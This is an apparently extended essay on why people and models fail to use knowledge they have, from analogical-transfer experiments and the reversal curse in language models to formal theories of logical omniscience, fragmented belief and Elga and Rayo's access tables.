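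Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether students benefited from having two stories or from comparing them. In their first experiment, 77 students at the University of Michigan read either two useful stories or one useful story and one irrelevant one. Half of each group also described how the stories were similar. In the second experiment, 97 students all read two useful stories, then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study. Some went straight to the radiation problem. The rest came back a week later to a different room and did another half-hour of unrelated work before trying the problem.

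The students in each condition fall into three groups: those who solved the problem without the hint, those who solved it only after the hint, and those who never solved it. The second and third columns of figures below are calculated by subtraction from the published percentages.

| Two useful stories | Solved unprompted | Solved only after the hint | Never solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compared, no delay | 47% | 21% | 32% |
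| Not compared, no delay | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| Compared, 30 minutes | 11% | 60% | 29% |
| Not compared, 30 minutes | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| Compared, one week | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| Not compared, one week | 6% | 32% | 62% |

With no delay, comparing the stories made students about three times as likely to solve the problem unprompted. After the hint, though, the students who hadn't compared them did at least as well. So comparing the stories made the idea more likely to occur to students, but didn't make them better at applying it. Each of these two groups had only 19 students, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference before the hint was statistically significant.

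Half an hour of questions about something else removed the benefit. Before the hint, none of the four groups with a delay did better than the roughly 10% success rate that Catrambone and Holyoak expected from students who had read no useful story. But in the group that compared the stories and waited 30 minutes, 71% could solve the problem once they had the hint, about the same as with no delay. These students still had the knowledge and could apply it, but it no longer came to mind without the hint.

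Context matters as well as time. Needham and Begg describe an experiment by Spencer and Weisberg in which a new experimenter handed out the radiation problem, printed in a different ink and typeface from the stories. Students no longer solved it unprompted. This may be because the surroundings had helped students in the earlier experiments. A problem that comes straight after two stories, from the same person and on the same kind of sheet, looks like part of the same exercise.

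Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got students to make the connection unprompted after a week and a change of setting. To do this, they used three stories, asked detailed questions that directed students to the relevant parts, and slightly reworded the radiation problem to bring out a feature it shared with the stories. The stories and questions changed what students stored, and the rewording changed the cue. Both changes were needed, which suggests that whether a person can use a fact in a new context depends on how they learned it as well as on the later question.

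### Toddlers and toy cars

Toddlers sometimes try to climb into tiny toy cars. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a girl called Madeleine knows that her toy car is tiny. She is aware that one hand is enough to lift it, yet she tries to climb inside. Another girl knows where a miniature slide is and tries to slide down it. Judy DeLoache, David Uttal and Karl Rosengren reported on errors like these in 2004.

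The children may only be pretending. In the video of Madeleine, the experimenter suggests that she pretend the toy is the big car, and a child who then puts a foot on it may just be cooperating. Benson-Tilsen reports a commenter's claim that many children in the actual study made similar errors without being told to pretend. If that's right, pretence can't be the whole explanation, though a child can also start pretending unprompted.

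The child may use what she sees in two separate ways. Recognising the object as a car makes her want to get in, and its size then guides her movements without affecting that decision. This is more plausible than her not having taken in the car's size at all, since a child who has just picked up the car had to judge how far to open her hand. DeLoache and her colleagues favoured a similar explanation, in which a weak ability to hold back an action also plays a part.

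That second part could also explain the behaviour on its own. If the child knows the car is too small but can't stop herself from doing what she usually does with cars, she is like the traveller who reaches for the wallet she left at home, and her knowledge isn't missing from the decision as Mara's was. Asking her whether the car is big or little while her foot is on its roof might help separate the explanations. But a toddler's answer could be hard to interpret, and the questions might make her forget about the car.

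### A fact learned in one direction

Jack could go from his neighbour's name to her apartment but not from the apartment to her name. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described a similar asymmetry in language models, which they called the "reversal curse". A model trained on the fact that A is B often couldn't answer a question that gave B and asked for A. It could reverse the statement when the question included it, so the model could do the reasoning but had trouble recalling the learned fact when given B. These tests used 2023 models and don't show how today's models would do.

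### Retrieval, combination and the cases between

The word lists show the clearest failures of retrieval, because the students did not have to combine any facts. The students who solved the radiation problem only after a hint are also examples, if retrieval includes noticing that a memory is relevant. So are the language models that could reverse a statement in their prompt but not one from their training. In all these cases, as with Mara, a reminder with little or no new information was enough for the stored knowledge to be used.

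The parade story is the best evidence of a failure to combine, because fewer of its readers could turn the general's manoeuvre into a treatment, even though they could look at it whenever they liked.

The failures of students who never solved the problem are harder to classify. In Catrambone and Holyoak's second experiment, the share of such students rose from about a third after 30 minutes to more than half after a week. People don't usually become worse at reasoning in a week, so many of them had probably forgotten the stories, which would be a failure of storage. Among students who had read only one useful story and hadn't compared it with anything, the hint raised the share of solvers only from 25% to 30%. They may have remembered too little of the story to use it, or they may have remembered it and been unable to apply it. The students who ignored their own plan for the general could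 also have failed at either storing the plan or applying it. The toddlers' failure may not have been one of knowledge.

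## Logical omniscience and the models that try to avoid it

The students who needed a hint had the general's story in memory but didn't use it. The usual formal model of knowledge can't represent them or Mara, because its agents are logically omniscient. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) credit the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with identifying this problem in an influential 1962 book.

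### From possible worlds to omniscience

In Hintikka's account, you know something when you have ruled out every possibility in which it is false. Suppose Mara's quiz will be on Monday or Tuesday, in the library or the gym. That makes four *possible worlds*, or complete ways things could be. She reads a notice listing the gym as the location, which rules out the two library worlds. The quiz is in the gym in both remaining worlds but on Monday in only one, so she knows the place but not the day.

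Rossi and Rosenkranz write the rule as f(w) ⊆ |φ| in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*. Here |φ| is the set of worlds where a sentence φ is true, and f(w) is the set of worlds that the agent's information leaves open when w is the actual world. The agent knows φ when every world in f(w) is also in |φ|.

The day of the quiz varies from world to world, but arithmetic doesn't, and that leads to trouble in four steps:

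1. "51 is not prime" is true in every possible world.
2. The worlds Mara considers possible are all possible worlds.
3. So "51 is not prime" is true in every world she considers possible.
4. So she knows that 51 is not prime.

None of these steps depends on anything Mara has learned. The model implies that she would know the result even if she had never heard of 17, and so would a newborn. It therefore can't distinguish someone who knows the product but fails to use it from someone who never learned it.

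In this model, Mara also knows the consequences of what she knows. Suppose she knows A, and knows that if A is true then B is true. Both hold in every world she considers possible, so B holds in all of them too, and she knows B. The same reasoning applies from B to C and on to the end of the longest proof, and none of the steps takes her any time.

(Step 1 needs worlds that obey arithmetic. A modeller can instead treat "51 is prime" as an unanalysed sentence that is true in some worlds and false in others, like the day of the quiz. Agents are then omniscient only about truths such as "51 is prime or it isn't". This makes the primality of 51 look like something Mara could only find out by observation.)

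Logical omniscience is awkward outside philosophy too. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, uses computer security as one example. Analysts want to reason about an eavesdropper who can't factor a large number, but in the possible-worlds model every eavesdropper already knows the factors.

Some logicians accept this as an idealisation. Rossi and Rosenkranz remark that nobody usually faults a principle of epistemic logic just because real people are too inattentive or rushed to follow it. They also cite the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who would keep the standard framework because a more complicated one might fit noise. That is reasonable if we want to know what an agent's information implies, but it doesn't help us explain Mara's inattention.

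Another defence is that people who seem ignorant of a logical truth are really ignorant about words. Schwarz imagines being outside in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is sure that it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so he is missing only a fact about the Fahrenheit scale. Someone who thought "prime" meant "odd" would be in a similar position with 51. But Mara can define "prime" and read "51", and Schwarz himself thinks that this defence doesn't explain cases like hers.

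### The same result for credences

The problem of logical omniscience also arises for credences. In a possible-worlds model, each world has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and an agent's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it's true. If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so the agent's credence in B is at least as high as its credence in A.

Let A be "the quiz is on Monday or it isn't", which has credence 1. There is no world where A is true and 51 is prime, so A entails that 51 is not prime. The credence in "51 is not prime" must then be at least 1, which is the maximum. So every coherent agent, meaning one whose credences obey these rules, is certain that 51 is not prime. Schwarz's example is the opinion that the twelfth digit of pi is probably greater than 3. That digit is 8, counting from the initial 3, so a coherent agent is certain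 that it is greater than 3.

The usual argument for being coherent is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who isn't, as he could with Mara's two tickets on 51. He can also exploit her if her credences ignore an entailment. Suppose a number is written on a face-down card. Mara's credence is 0.8 that the number is 51 but only 0.5 that it isn't prime, although the first entails the second. At those prices, the bookmaker can sell her a ticket for 80 cents that pays her a dollar if the number is 51, and buy one from her for 50 cents that pays him a dollar if the number isn't prime, leaving her 30 cents down before the card is turned over.

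- If the card says 51, she collects a dollar and pays out a dollar.
- If it has some other number that isn't prime, she pays out a dollar and collects nothing.
- If it has a prime, no money changes hands.

She loses at least 30 cents in every possible world, but the argument leaves out what it would cost her to find out which worlds are possible. For 51 that cost is trivial, but for a six-hundred-digit number, searching for a factor might cost far more than she could ever lose on the bets. So the argument shows that her prices are faulty by the standard of an agent for whom computation is free. Ian Hacking and Daniel Garber proposed weaker versions of probability theory for agents who don't yet know every logical truth.

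### Which part of omniscience Mara breaks

Logical omniscience is a bundle of separate properties, and a model can drop some of them while keeping others.

| Property | What it requires | Does Mara have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing all logical truths | If A is a logical truth, the agent knows A | No, she misses "51 is not prime" |
| Closure under implication | An agent who knows A, and knows that A implies B, knows B | Apparently not |
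| Closure under equivalence | An agent who knows A knows any B that is true in exactly the same worlds | No, she knows only one of "3 × 17 = 51" and "51 is not prime" |
| Closure under conjunction | An agent who knows A and knows B knows "A and B" | Probably, in this case |

We say "apparently" because it is hard to test whether her knowledge is closed under implication. We would have to establish that she knows that if 3 × 17 is 51, then 51 is not prime. But if the examiner asks her about this, he has to mention 3 × 17, and that prompts her to correct herself. The best evidence that she knows the implication is that she used the same step with 15.

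She would surely accept both the product and the definition of a prime if the examiner read them out together, so conjunction isn't her problem, though it may be one for Schwarz at the chessboard.

Closure under equivalence is a stronger assumption than it looks. Logical truths are all true in every world, so they are all equivalent. An agent who knows one of them, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and whose knowledge is closed under equivalence therefore knows them all. Suppose she can also infer B from "A and B". When A entails B, A is equivalent to "A and B", so if she knows A, she knows "A and B", and therefore B. Her knowledge is then closed under logical consequence again.

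Rossi and Rosenkranz show how to construct equivalents of a sentence that nobody could recognise as equivalent to it. Any sentence φ is equivalent to "if (if φ then ξ) then φ", where ξ is any sentence. When φ is true, so is the whole. When φ is false, "if φ then ξ" is true, so the whole is false. Replacing each φ in the result with another sentence of the same form, using a new ξ, doubles the number of φs, which passes a million after twenty rounds. Logicians call a model *hyperintensional* if an agent in it can know one of two equivalent sentences without knowing the other. Rossi (2025), in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, takes this approach to justification and possibility as well as knowledge.

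A model that explains these cases also has to let the same fact be available for one purpose and not for another. Breaking the right properties isn't enough for this, because each property relates different sentences for an agent in one state of mind, while our puzzle is about one fact in different contexts. Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name is an especially clear example. Halpern and Pucella compare four repairs to the standard model, and we can check whether each one meets this requirement.

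### Writing down what the agent knows

The crudest way to avoid logical omniscience is to list the sentences the agent knows. For each world w, the modeller specifies a set of sentences C(w), and the agent knows a sentence at w exactly when it is in C(w). Mara's list includes "3 × 17 = 51", the definition of a prime and "15 is not prime", but not "51 is not prime".

Representing an agent's knowledge as a list of sentences removes omniscience completely, but Halpern and Pucella prove that no general law of knowledge holds on this approach. For example, a list can contain "A and B" but not A. The modeller also has to say where the list comes from. We left "51 is not prime" off Mara's list because we had already heard her answer, so the list records her lapse but doesn't explain it.

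*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) offers a more useful version, in which an agent explicitly believes the sentences on its list, called a *belief base*. It implicitly believes whatever holds in every situation that fits both the list and the background facts that all agents take for granted. Let p be "3 × 17 = 51" and q be "51 is not prime", and let the background include "if p then q". If Mara's base contains p but not q, she believes q only implicitly. Someone whose base lacks p need not believe q even implicitly. So Lorini's model, unlike Hintikka's, can distinguish Mara from someone who never learned the product.

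It doesn't handle her actual answer well. Mara said that 51 is prime, so her base should contain "not q" as well as p. No situation fits p, "not q" and the background together. With no situations left, every sentence counts as true in all of them, so she implicitly believes everything. Lorini works with models that exclude such agents.

Lists fail the test because Jack's list either includes "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" or it doesn't. One could avoid this problem by treating the two questions as two different worlds, with the sentence on his list in only one of them. But then nothing in the model would connect the two lists, even though both questions concern a single memory.

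### Filtering by awareness or topic

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a less drastic fix that kept the possible worlds and added, for each world w, a set A(w) of sentences the agent is *aware* of. The agent knows φ at w when φ is true in every world she considers possible and is also in A(w). They also introduced a model of "local reasoning", which is closer to theories of the fragmented mind.

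Economists usually take awareness to mean having the right concepts. For example, someone considering the outcomes of a military attack may be unable to imagine some of them, and so can't know whether they will happen. On this reading, the model is wrong about Mara. She has the concepts of 51 and of a prime, so in the model "51 is not prime" passes the filter and she knows it.

We could instead leave "51 is not prime" out of A(w) without giving a reason, but this is the list again. It also produces the wrong kind of failure, because a filter can only take knowledge away. Mara can say "I don't know" in this model, but she can't believe that 51 is prime, since that is true in no world she considers possible. The filter also leaves her credences unchanged. Halpern and Pucella show that equivalent sentences still get the same probability in an awareness model, so her credence that 51 is not prime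 remains 1.

The approach is more useful when the modeller doesn't know or care how an agent reasons. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice wondering whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Even if Alice doesn't know Eve's method, she can consider worlds where Eve is aware of the message and worlds where she isn't, and weigh them against each other. Logicians continue to develop the approach, for instance in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025).

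Much of the recent debate is about a related filter, which lets a sentence through if the agent grasps its topic. Kubyshkina and Petrolo apply it to ignorance, using an example from Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew whether England could avoid a war with France. The claim "England can avoid a war with France" is equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or can't avoid a nuclear war with France". It would be odd to say that William knew the second half, because he had no concept of nuclear war. In their model, an agent is ignorant whether φ is true if she doesn't grasp its topic or if φ is true in some of the worlds open to her and false in others. The model avoids all three forms of omniscience they consider: knowing all logical truths, closure under implication and closure under equivalence.

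But by the same definition, Mara isn't ignorant of whether 51 is prime, because she grasps the topic and 51 is composite in every world. In the model, William can miss a logical truth because he lacked a concept, but Mara has all the concepts she needs.

Rossi and Rosenkranz use a drawing of a trefoil knot to identify a deeper problem. Trefoils are chiral, meaning you can't turn or slide one to match its mirror image. Learning this takes expert testimony, some advanced mathematics or difficult mental rotation. A person who recognises a trefoil but has never considered chirality doesn't grasp that topic, so a topic filter correctly allows her not to know that the drawing is chiral.

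Now suppose she is in a position to know that the drawing is a trefoil *or* is chiral. This statement brings in the topic of chirality and, because trefoils are chiral, is true only in worlds where the drawing is chiral. So the theory implies that she is in a position to know that it's chiral, though nobody has explained anything to her. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the card with the hidden number. If Mara knew that the number was 51 or wasn't prime, the theory would imply that she was in a position to know that it wasn't prime, without doing any division.

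Topic filters alone therefore don't pass the test. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) combine topics with the ideas that knowledge can be fragmented and that an agent can lose it by learning more.

### Adding impossible worlds

The third repair adds *impossible worlds* to the model without changing how the agent reasons. Each impossible world has an arbitrary set of sentences, and a sentence is true there exactly when it is in the set. The agent still knows whatever is true in every world she considers possible, but some of those worlds may now be impossible ones where 51 is prime.

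Halpern and Pucella use this to describe Alice, who has no idea whether some number n is prime. She considers one world where it is and one where it isn't. One of these must be impossible, but she can't tell which, and she knows that she doesn't know. Mara has no doubts about 51, so we can model her using only worlds where 3 × 17 is 51 and 51 is prime. Both of her answers are true in all of these worlds. Neither lists with a consistency requirement nor filters could represent both answers.

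The same goes for her credences. Earlier she had credence 0.9 that 3 × 17 is 51 and credence 0.9 that 51 is prime, which no ordinary weighting allows. Three worlds are enough to produce them:

| World | Weight | 3 × 17 = 51 | 51 is prime |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | true | false |
| Impossible | 0.8 | true | true |
| Impossible | 0.1 | false | true |

The weights add up to 1 as usual, and each credence comes to 0.9. For probability, then, impossible worlds do something that awareness can't.

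The drawback of impossible worlds is that nothing restricts what they make true. An impossible world can make both φ and "not φ" true, and if it has a weight of 0.5 while an ordinary world has the rest, the credences in φ and "not φ" add up to 1.5. Halpern and Pucella show that without further conditions, the only constraint on a credence is that it lies between 0 and 1. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, points out that if these worlds are unrestricted, it is easy to model agents who can't make even the most elementary deduction. It is much harder to model someone like Mara, who makes most of the easy ones. Requiring every world to respect all obvious single steps would bring back omniscience, because a long proof is a chain of such steps and each world would then respect the whole proof.

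Choosing the worlds is also difficult. If Mara closely examined a world where 51 is prime and multiplication works normally, she would find that 3 × 17 = 51, which contradicts 51 being prime. Schwarz doubts that people who miss a fact like this have any such world in mind. Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe worlds in outline without checking the details. In their construction, the agent starts with every world that fits the outline and uses a test T to discard those it can recognise as impossible.

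Suppose Mara wants to know whether 51, 57 and 91 are prime. She starts with eight worlds, one for each combination of answers. Testing only for divisibility by 3 rules out the six worlds where 51 or 57 is prime. The remaining two differ on whether 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Testing for divisibility by 7 as well leaves only the correct world. Her knowledge can therefore grow gradually with effort, which is an advance on the standard model.

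The test still gives the same result for every question. Once Mara has tried 3, the worlds where 51 is prime are ruled out, and she knows that 51 isn't prime whether she is taking a quiz or sharing out eggs. If she hasn't, those worlds remain, whatever she is doing. Jack's two questions raise the same problem, because he either considers a world where someone else lives in 23-H or he doesn't, whichever question he is answering.

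### Asking an algorithm

In *algorithmic knowledge*, the last of the four, the modeller specifies the algorithm an agent uses to get its answers. The algorithm takes a sentence φ and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows φ when the answer is "Yes". In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, the algorithm also takes the agent's current data and the state of the whole system.

Here is an algorithm for Mara. To check a multiplication, it does the sum and compares the results. To check whether n is prime, it goes through these steps in order:

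1. If n is even and greater than 2, return "No".
2. If n is in a short table of familiar products, such as 15 = 3 × 5 and 21 = 3 × 7, return "No".
3. If the current data include a product equal to n, return "No".
4. Otherwise, return "Yes".

It returns "Yes" for "3 × 17 = 51". For "15 is prime", it stops at the second step and returns "No". Ten questions after the multiplication, the product is no longer in the current data, so for "51 is prime" it reaches the last step and returns "Yes". If someone then says "three seventeens", the product is back in the data, and it returns "No" to the same question at the third step.

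That reproduces everything Mara did, including the effect of the reminder, and it passes the test, at least for her. The algorithm can work out 3 × 17 throughout, but it uses that ability when the question is about multiplication and not when it is about primes. The other three repairs can also give one answer about the product and another about the prime, but by treating two sentences differently. In this one, a single process produces both answers, and we can see where it left out the product.

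The algorithm isn't *sound*, meaning that its definite answers aren't always correct. A sound version would have returned "?" for 51, and Mara would have hesitated. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* includes the result that sound algorithms are a special case of awareness, so if we required soundness, we could no longer model her confident mistake.

Jack's case is harder to model. The algorithm takes whole sentences, and a sentence about who lives in 23-H has to include a name. Asking whether Beatrice Ogden lives there gives him the name he was trying to remember. To describe his failure, we would have to let the algorithm take open questions and return names. This seems a modest change, because the definition already has a place for the question, unlike those based on lists, awareness sets or impossible worlds.

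This approach doesn't explain why the algorithm has the steps it does. We wrote Mara's steps after hearing her answers, and we could have written others for her brother just as easily. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that for any finite set of sentences, each of the four repairs can describe an agent who knows exactly those sentences. (In an awareness model, this may require an agent who considers no world possible at all.) The proof simply uses the set as the list, or has the algorithm return "Yes" for its members and for nothing else. So the fact that a model fits Mara's answers is no evidence for it. The advantage of an algorithm is that we may have other reasons to believe the agent uses it.

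One example from computer security is a standard model of an attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. The attacker can split up messages and decrypt them with keys he has, but he can't break encryption. If he intercepts an encrypted message, he can't read it until he intercepts another that contains the key next to a greeting. He can then separate the key from the greeting and decrypt the first message. Halpern and Pucella describe an algorithm that searches for such a derivation. Its rules are based on what encryption allows, not on any particular attacker's record of successes.

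Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* replaces the arbitrary algorithm with a deductive system, so that an agent explicitly knows what it can derive by a fixed set of rules. This gives the model a tidy logic, but the model can no longer explain Mara's failure. If her facts include the product and her rules include the step from a product to "not prime", she can derive that 51 isn't prime, whatever the examiner asks. She therefore counts as knowing it, even though she failed to look for the derivation.

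### Budgets and tasks

If reasoning uses up resources, we could include those resources in the model. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for evidence. In one of its examples, a robot explores a network of places, and each path uses some of its battery. The model describes what the robot can know with a given amount of charge. The paper also allows logical truths to require resources, partly because some mathematical proofs are hard.

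However, the model assigns costs to sets of worlds, and all logical truths are true in the same set, so learning that 51 is not prime costs exactly as much as learning the hardest theorem. One of the model's conditions makes this worse: a budget that is enough for some piece of evidence is also enough for anything weaker. A logical truth is weaker than every piece of evidence, so a robot with enough budget to look into the next room also has enough to learn every mathematical truth. This problem, too, comes from closure under equivalence. A modeller could avoid it by treating the primality of 51 as a fact that varies between worlds. The model would then handle looking up the answer quite well, but it would not handle working it out as well.

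Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, assigns the costs to inferences instead. He asks which logical consequences are accessible to an agent, given what she explicitly accepts, and models the cost of her inferences as she carries out a particular task with a strategy she has chosen. This suits the puzzle better because the task is part of the model. Mara's two questions would be two tasks, for which she could have different strategies. Cost alone can't explain why she missed such an easy division. Her strategy for recognising primes must have left it out, and we would still need to know why she has that strategy.

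## Fragmented belief and access tables

Most repairs to epistemic logic start with a single body of belief and weaken it, but one can also start with several. The philosopher David Lewis did so in *Logic for equivocators* (1982), using his own mistake about the geography of Princeton, New Jersey. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. If he was right about the directions, the street and the railroad were at least 50 degrees apart, so they couldn't be roughly parallel.

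Lewis held each of these beliefs but denied that he had ever believed all three together. His beliefs came in overlapping *fragments*, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railroad, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. He didn't notice the conflict because no situation brought both fragments into use at once. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

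Fragments also limit the damage that a contradiction does. Lewis's contradictory beliefs plainly didn't make him believe everything. But if a possible-worlds model treated his beliefs as a single body, no world would fit them all, and he would count as believing every proposition, including that Princeton is in France.

Robert Stalnaker, in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, used fragments to explain why people fail to draw conclusions from what they believe. A person can have two stable belief states, or fragments, each of which guides them in a different kind of situation. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) gives the example of a man who knows in one fragment that it's raining, and in another that AC Milan's match will be cancelled if it rains. Unless he puts the two together, he can know both and still not know that the match is off.

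This doesn't yet help with Mara, because "51 is not prime" is true in every world and so belongs to every fragment. Stalnaker therefore added the idea that people who miss a logical truth are missing a contingent fact about words, in this case that "51 is prime" expresses something false. On its own, this idea doesn't help either, because that fact follows from what Mara knows about the words and about multiplication. Stalnaker saw the same difficulty in his own knowledge of a certain logical system. He knew that its axioms expressed truths and that its rules preserved truth, but he didn't know all its theorems. His answer was that knowledge about words can be fragmented too. Mara might have what she knows about the product in one fragment and what she knows about primes in another.

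Each fragment is still closed under logic, even though closure caused the original problem. Stalnaker kept closure because he held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Suppose you believe it's raining and take an umbrella. Every world where it's raining is also one where it's raining or snowing. Your action therefore suits worlds where that weaker claim and your other beliefs are true, so you count as believing the weaker claim too. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reviews Daniel Greco's argument that anyone who explains belief through action in this way faces the same problem, whatever they think beliefs are made of.

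### Frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern's model of local reasoning formalizes fragments. In Hintikka's model, an agent at a world w has one set of worlds that her information leaves open. In a local-reasoning model, she has a family of nonempty sets of worlds, C(w) = {T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ}, each containing the worlds left open in one *frame of mind*. She believes φ when φ is true at every world in at least one of these sets, that is, when T ⊆ |φ| for some T in C(w).

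In Lewis's example, if the street and the railroad can each run east–west, north–south or northeast–southwest, there are nine possible worlds. His first frame of mind leaves open only the world where both run east–west, and his second only the world where both run north–south.

| Sentence | First frame | Second frame | Does Lewis believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassau Street runs east–west | true | false | Yes |
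| The railroad runs north–south | false | true | Yes |
| The two are parallel | true | true | Yes |
| All three of the above | false | false | No |

Lewis couldn't have reached his later opinion, that Nassau Street and the railroad both run northeast–southwest, just by pooling his earlier beliefs, because the world where that is true is in neither frame. The two frames have no world in common, so he had to give up some of those beliefs.

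By the same definition, Lewis believes that Nassau Street does *not* run east–west, because that is true in his second frame. He can therefore believe a sentence and its negation, but not their conjunction, because no world makes the conjunction true and every frame contains at least one world.

The model drops closure under conjunction but keeps most of the rest of logical omniscience. The agent believes every logical truth in every frame, and if she believes A, she believes everything that A alone entails. She can miss a conclusion only when it depends on premises from different frames. This fits the case of AC Milan's supporter, but it fits Mara's only if we add Stalnaker's idea about words, because the sentence she got wrong is false in all the worlds in all her frames.

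The frames also have no labels showing when each is used. The model represents Lewis's two pictures of Princeton, but not which one he uses when he walks to the station. A neighbour who used the same two pictures on the opposite occasions would have exactly the same family of sets. The same problem arises for Mara and her brother.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo add the missing labels with an *access table*. Each row lists the information available to an agent in one kind of situation where she has to answer or act. In Mara's table, the row for multiplying 3 by 17 contains the correct product, but the row for judging whether 51 is prime contains the false information that it is. Her brother's table is correct in the row for primes and wrong in the row for multiplication.

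The puzzle about English words that end in "mt" shows how an access table works. Someone who can use and spell "dreamt" might get stuck on the puzzle, then solve it a minute later.

| What she has to do | Available while she is stuck | Available after she solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Write "dreamt" in an essay | "dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t | the same |
| Say whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | "dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t | the same |
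| Name an English word ending in "mt" | nothing relevant | "dreamt" is an English word, spelled d-r-e-a-m-t |

At the moment of insight, only the last row changes. The new entry there is information that the other two rows already contained, which is why people who hear the answer feel that they knew it all along. Elga and Rayo call this information becoming accessible for a new purpose. (They doubt that the solver also learns something new, but they don't argue the point in that paper.)

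An agent doesn't have to be able to put the entries into words. Elga and Rayo describe a brain-damaged patient, known as D.F., who couldn't say or show with her hand which way a slot was tilted. But when she had to post a card through it, she turned the card to the right angle without error. Her two rows differ in how she has to give the answer. Most cyclists have conflicting information in two rows. Anyone who can ride a bicycle usually starts a right turn by steering slightly left, but when asked how they turn, most cyclists say they start by steering right.

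Elga and Rayo argue that describing beliefs more finely would not let us do without the rows. We could say that Jack believes that his neighbour is Beatrice Ogden when he thinks of her under her name, but not when he thinks of her as the person in 23-H. This pairs a belief with a condition for using it, so they count it as an access table in different notation. They seem to be right, which also means that calling something an access table commits us to very little.

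In their later paper, Elga and Rayo replace the information in each row with a probability function that gives the agent's credences in that situation. Let D be the claim that "dreamt" is an English word spelled d-r-e-a-m-t. While the solver is stuck, her current row gives D a low probability, and any row for a situation in which someone has mentioned the word gives it a high one.

The low number can mislead, because it implies a high probability that there is no such word, which she has never believed. Bjerring and Tang suggest it would be more natural to say she has no credence in D either way while she is stuck, but a standard probability function has to assign D a value. We also couldn't check the number by offering her a bet, because we would have to mention "dreamt" to describe it, and that would move her to another row.

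For this reason, Elga and Rayo don't adopt the rule from local reasoning, on which the agent believes whatever holds in at least one frame. The stuck solver would then believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. If we required D to hold in every row instead, she wouldn't believe it. They propose that we attribute a belief to an agent when her table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour typical of someone who holds it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge, for example, will typically look there when she wants one, offer one to a thirsty guest and be surprised to find the shelf empty. They offer this as a heuristic and don't say how much behaviour is enough.

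### Watson and the note

The probabilities matter when an agent has to decide what to do. In the case of Dr Watson, who has seconds to solve a logic problem before a bomb goes off, Elga and Rayo add that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within reach. Watson should obviously read the note, even though reading it takes a tiny bit of effort.

Standard decision theory implies that Watson shouldn't read the note. Suppose that the problem has a yes-or-no answer, that surviving is worth 1,000 units of utility to him, and that reaching for the note lowers his utility by 1. The answer is a logical truth, so a coherent agent gives it probability 1. The expected utility is then 1,000 for answering at once and 999 for reading the note first. By the usual rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility, Watson should give the right answer immediately, but he can't because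 he doesn't know what it is.

Now suppose he gives each answer a credence of one half. Answering at once is worth 500, and reading the note is still worth 999. He should read it unless he is more than 99.9% sure of the answer.

Elga and Rayo get this result with their *fragmented choice rule*. An agent in choice condition c should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to P_c, the probability function in the row for c in her table. If her table has only one row, this is the standard rule. There is some sense in which it is smart for the actual Watson to look, even if a perfectly rational Watson would know the answer without help, and the standard theory gives us no way to express it.

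So far, a single row with a middling credence has been enough, and we haven't needed fragments. Elga and Rayo find two problems with simply allowing people to have incoherent credences instead. The first is that a decision theory for incoherent agents has to specify which description of an option counts. If you have to press a piano key with the ring finger of your left hand, you could think of it as using the second finger from the left or the fourth from the right. If your credences are incoherent, the same action may have a different expected value under each description.

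The other problem is that too much becomes permissible. Watson needn't see the answer to a hard problem, but if he understands the word "and", he shouldn't be more confident that it's sunny and windy than that it's sunny. We want to require him to respect obvious entailments like this one and leave him free to miss the rest. We can't do this with a single set of credences, because long proofs are chains of obvious steps. If his credence never falls at any step, it is no lower in the last sentence than in the first.

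### Competence spread across the rows

Elga and Rayo solve this problem by spreading the obvious entailments over different rows. When an agent attends to certain sentences, the words "and", "or" and "not" have to behave normally with respect to those sentences. They needn't behave normally for sentences that she isn't attending to. If A and B are sentences she has in mind, the probabilities in her current row must satisfy these conditions:

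- P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) and no greater than P(B)

They call this *local coherence*. For example, suppose Watson is attending to "it's sunny" and to "it's windy and raining" but not separately to "it's raining". He can't be more confident in the conjunction of the first two sentences than in either of them. But he may, for the moment, be more confident that it's windy and raining than that it's raining. Elga and Rayo compare this to attending to a forest without attending to each tree, though they accept a referee's point that "it's raining" would probably be on Watson's mind too.

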